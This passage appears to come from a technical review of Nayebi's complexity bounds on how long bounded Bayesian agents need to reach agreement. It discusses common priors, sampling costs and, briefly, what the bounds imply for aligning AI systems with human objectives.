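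A later version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, has a lower bound that also grows with D, on the order of MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)) bits. The bound covers protocols in which the agents first build a common prior and each bit changes the likelihoods by at most a constant factor. But it also assumes partitions that already pass Hellman and Samet's test, which means that a single distribution fits the agents' posteriors before anyone speaks. It is therefore unclear why they would need a long conversation to build a common prior.

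### When the cost is exponential

Nayebi's bounded agents imitate perfect Bayesians with a tree of samples, as in Aaronson's simulation, so their computing time is exponential in the length of the conversation. In Nayebi's bound, the term for building the common prior has an exponent that grows with N²D, and the term for agreeing afterwards has the exponent 9M²N⁷/(ε²δ²). D is exponential in the number of facts that describe a state, so the first term is doubly exponential in that number.

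A common prior removes only the first term. For two agents with a common prior, a single task and ε = δ = 1/2, *Intrinsic Barriers* puts the number of subroutine calls at about 10 to the power of 1.9 × 10¹³. Aaronson's figure for the same ε and δ, 2³⁶⁸⁶⁴, has only about 11,000 digits, so a loose bound may account for much of the larger number.

Nayebi suggests that the agents could avoid the explosion by limiting themselves to a few tasks with few states, or by using distributions from which they can sample efficiently after hearing a message. If a state consists of independent yes-or-no facts, for example, an agent who learns some of them can fix those and draw the rest one at a time. Efficient sampling doesn't shorten the conversation, though, so agents without a common prior may still need a number of messages proportional to D. Nayebi suggests that combining a common prior with efficient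 sampling could make the problem tractable.

He also proves that agents who rely on samples drawn in advance may need on the order of 1/ν of them to detect a prior distance of ν, which is exponential in D if ν is about e^(−D). Priors this close would normally produce almost identical estimates, so the agents could approximately agree without noticing the difference. The difference would matter if they later learned something comparably unlikely, or if the rare states on which they differed were dangerous.

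Nayebi is concerned with dangerous states because he wants to apply the framework to AI alignment. His agents are people and AI systems, and the tasks are the objectives on which they should agree. He concludes that encoding all human values is intractable, and that developers should seek agreement on a small set of them and test the states that matter most for safety rather than every state. He also suggests that AI systems trained largely on human-made data may start with priors close to people's. The better supported part of this argument is that agreeing on more objectives takes more work, but that work grows only in proportion to M, so it becomes exponential only if the number of separate objectives does.
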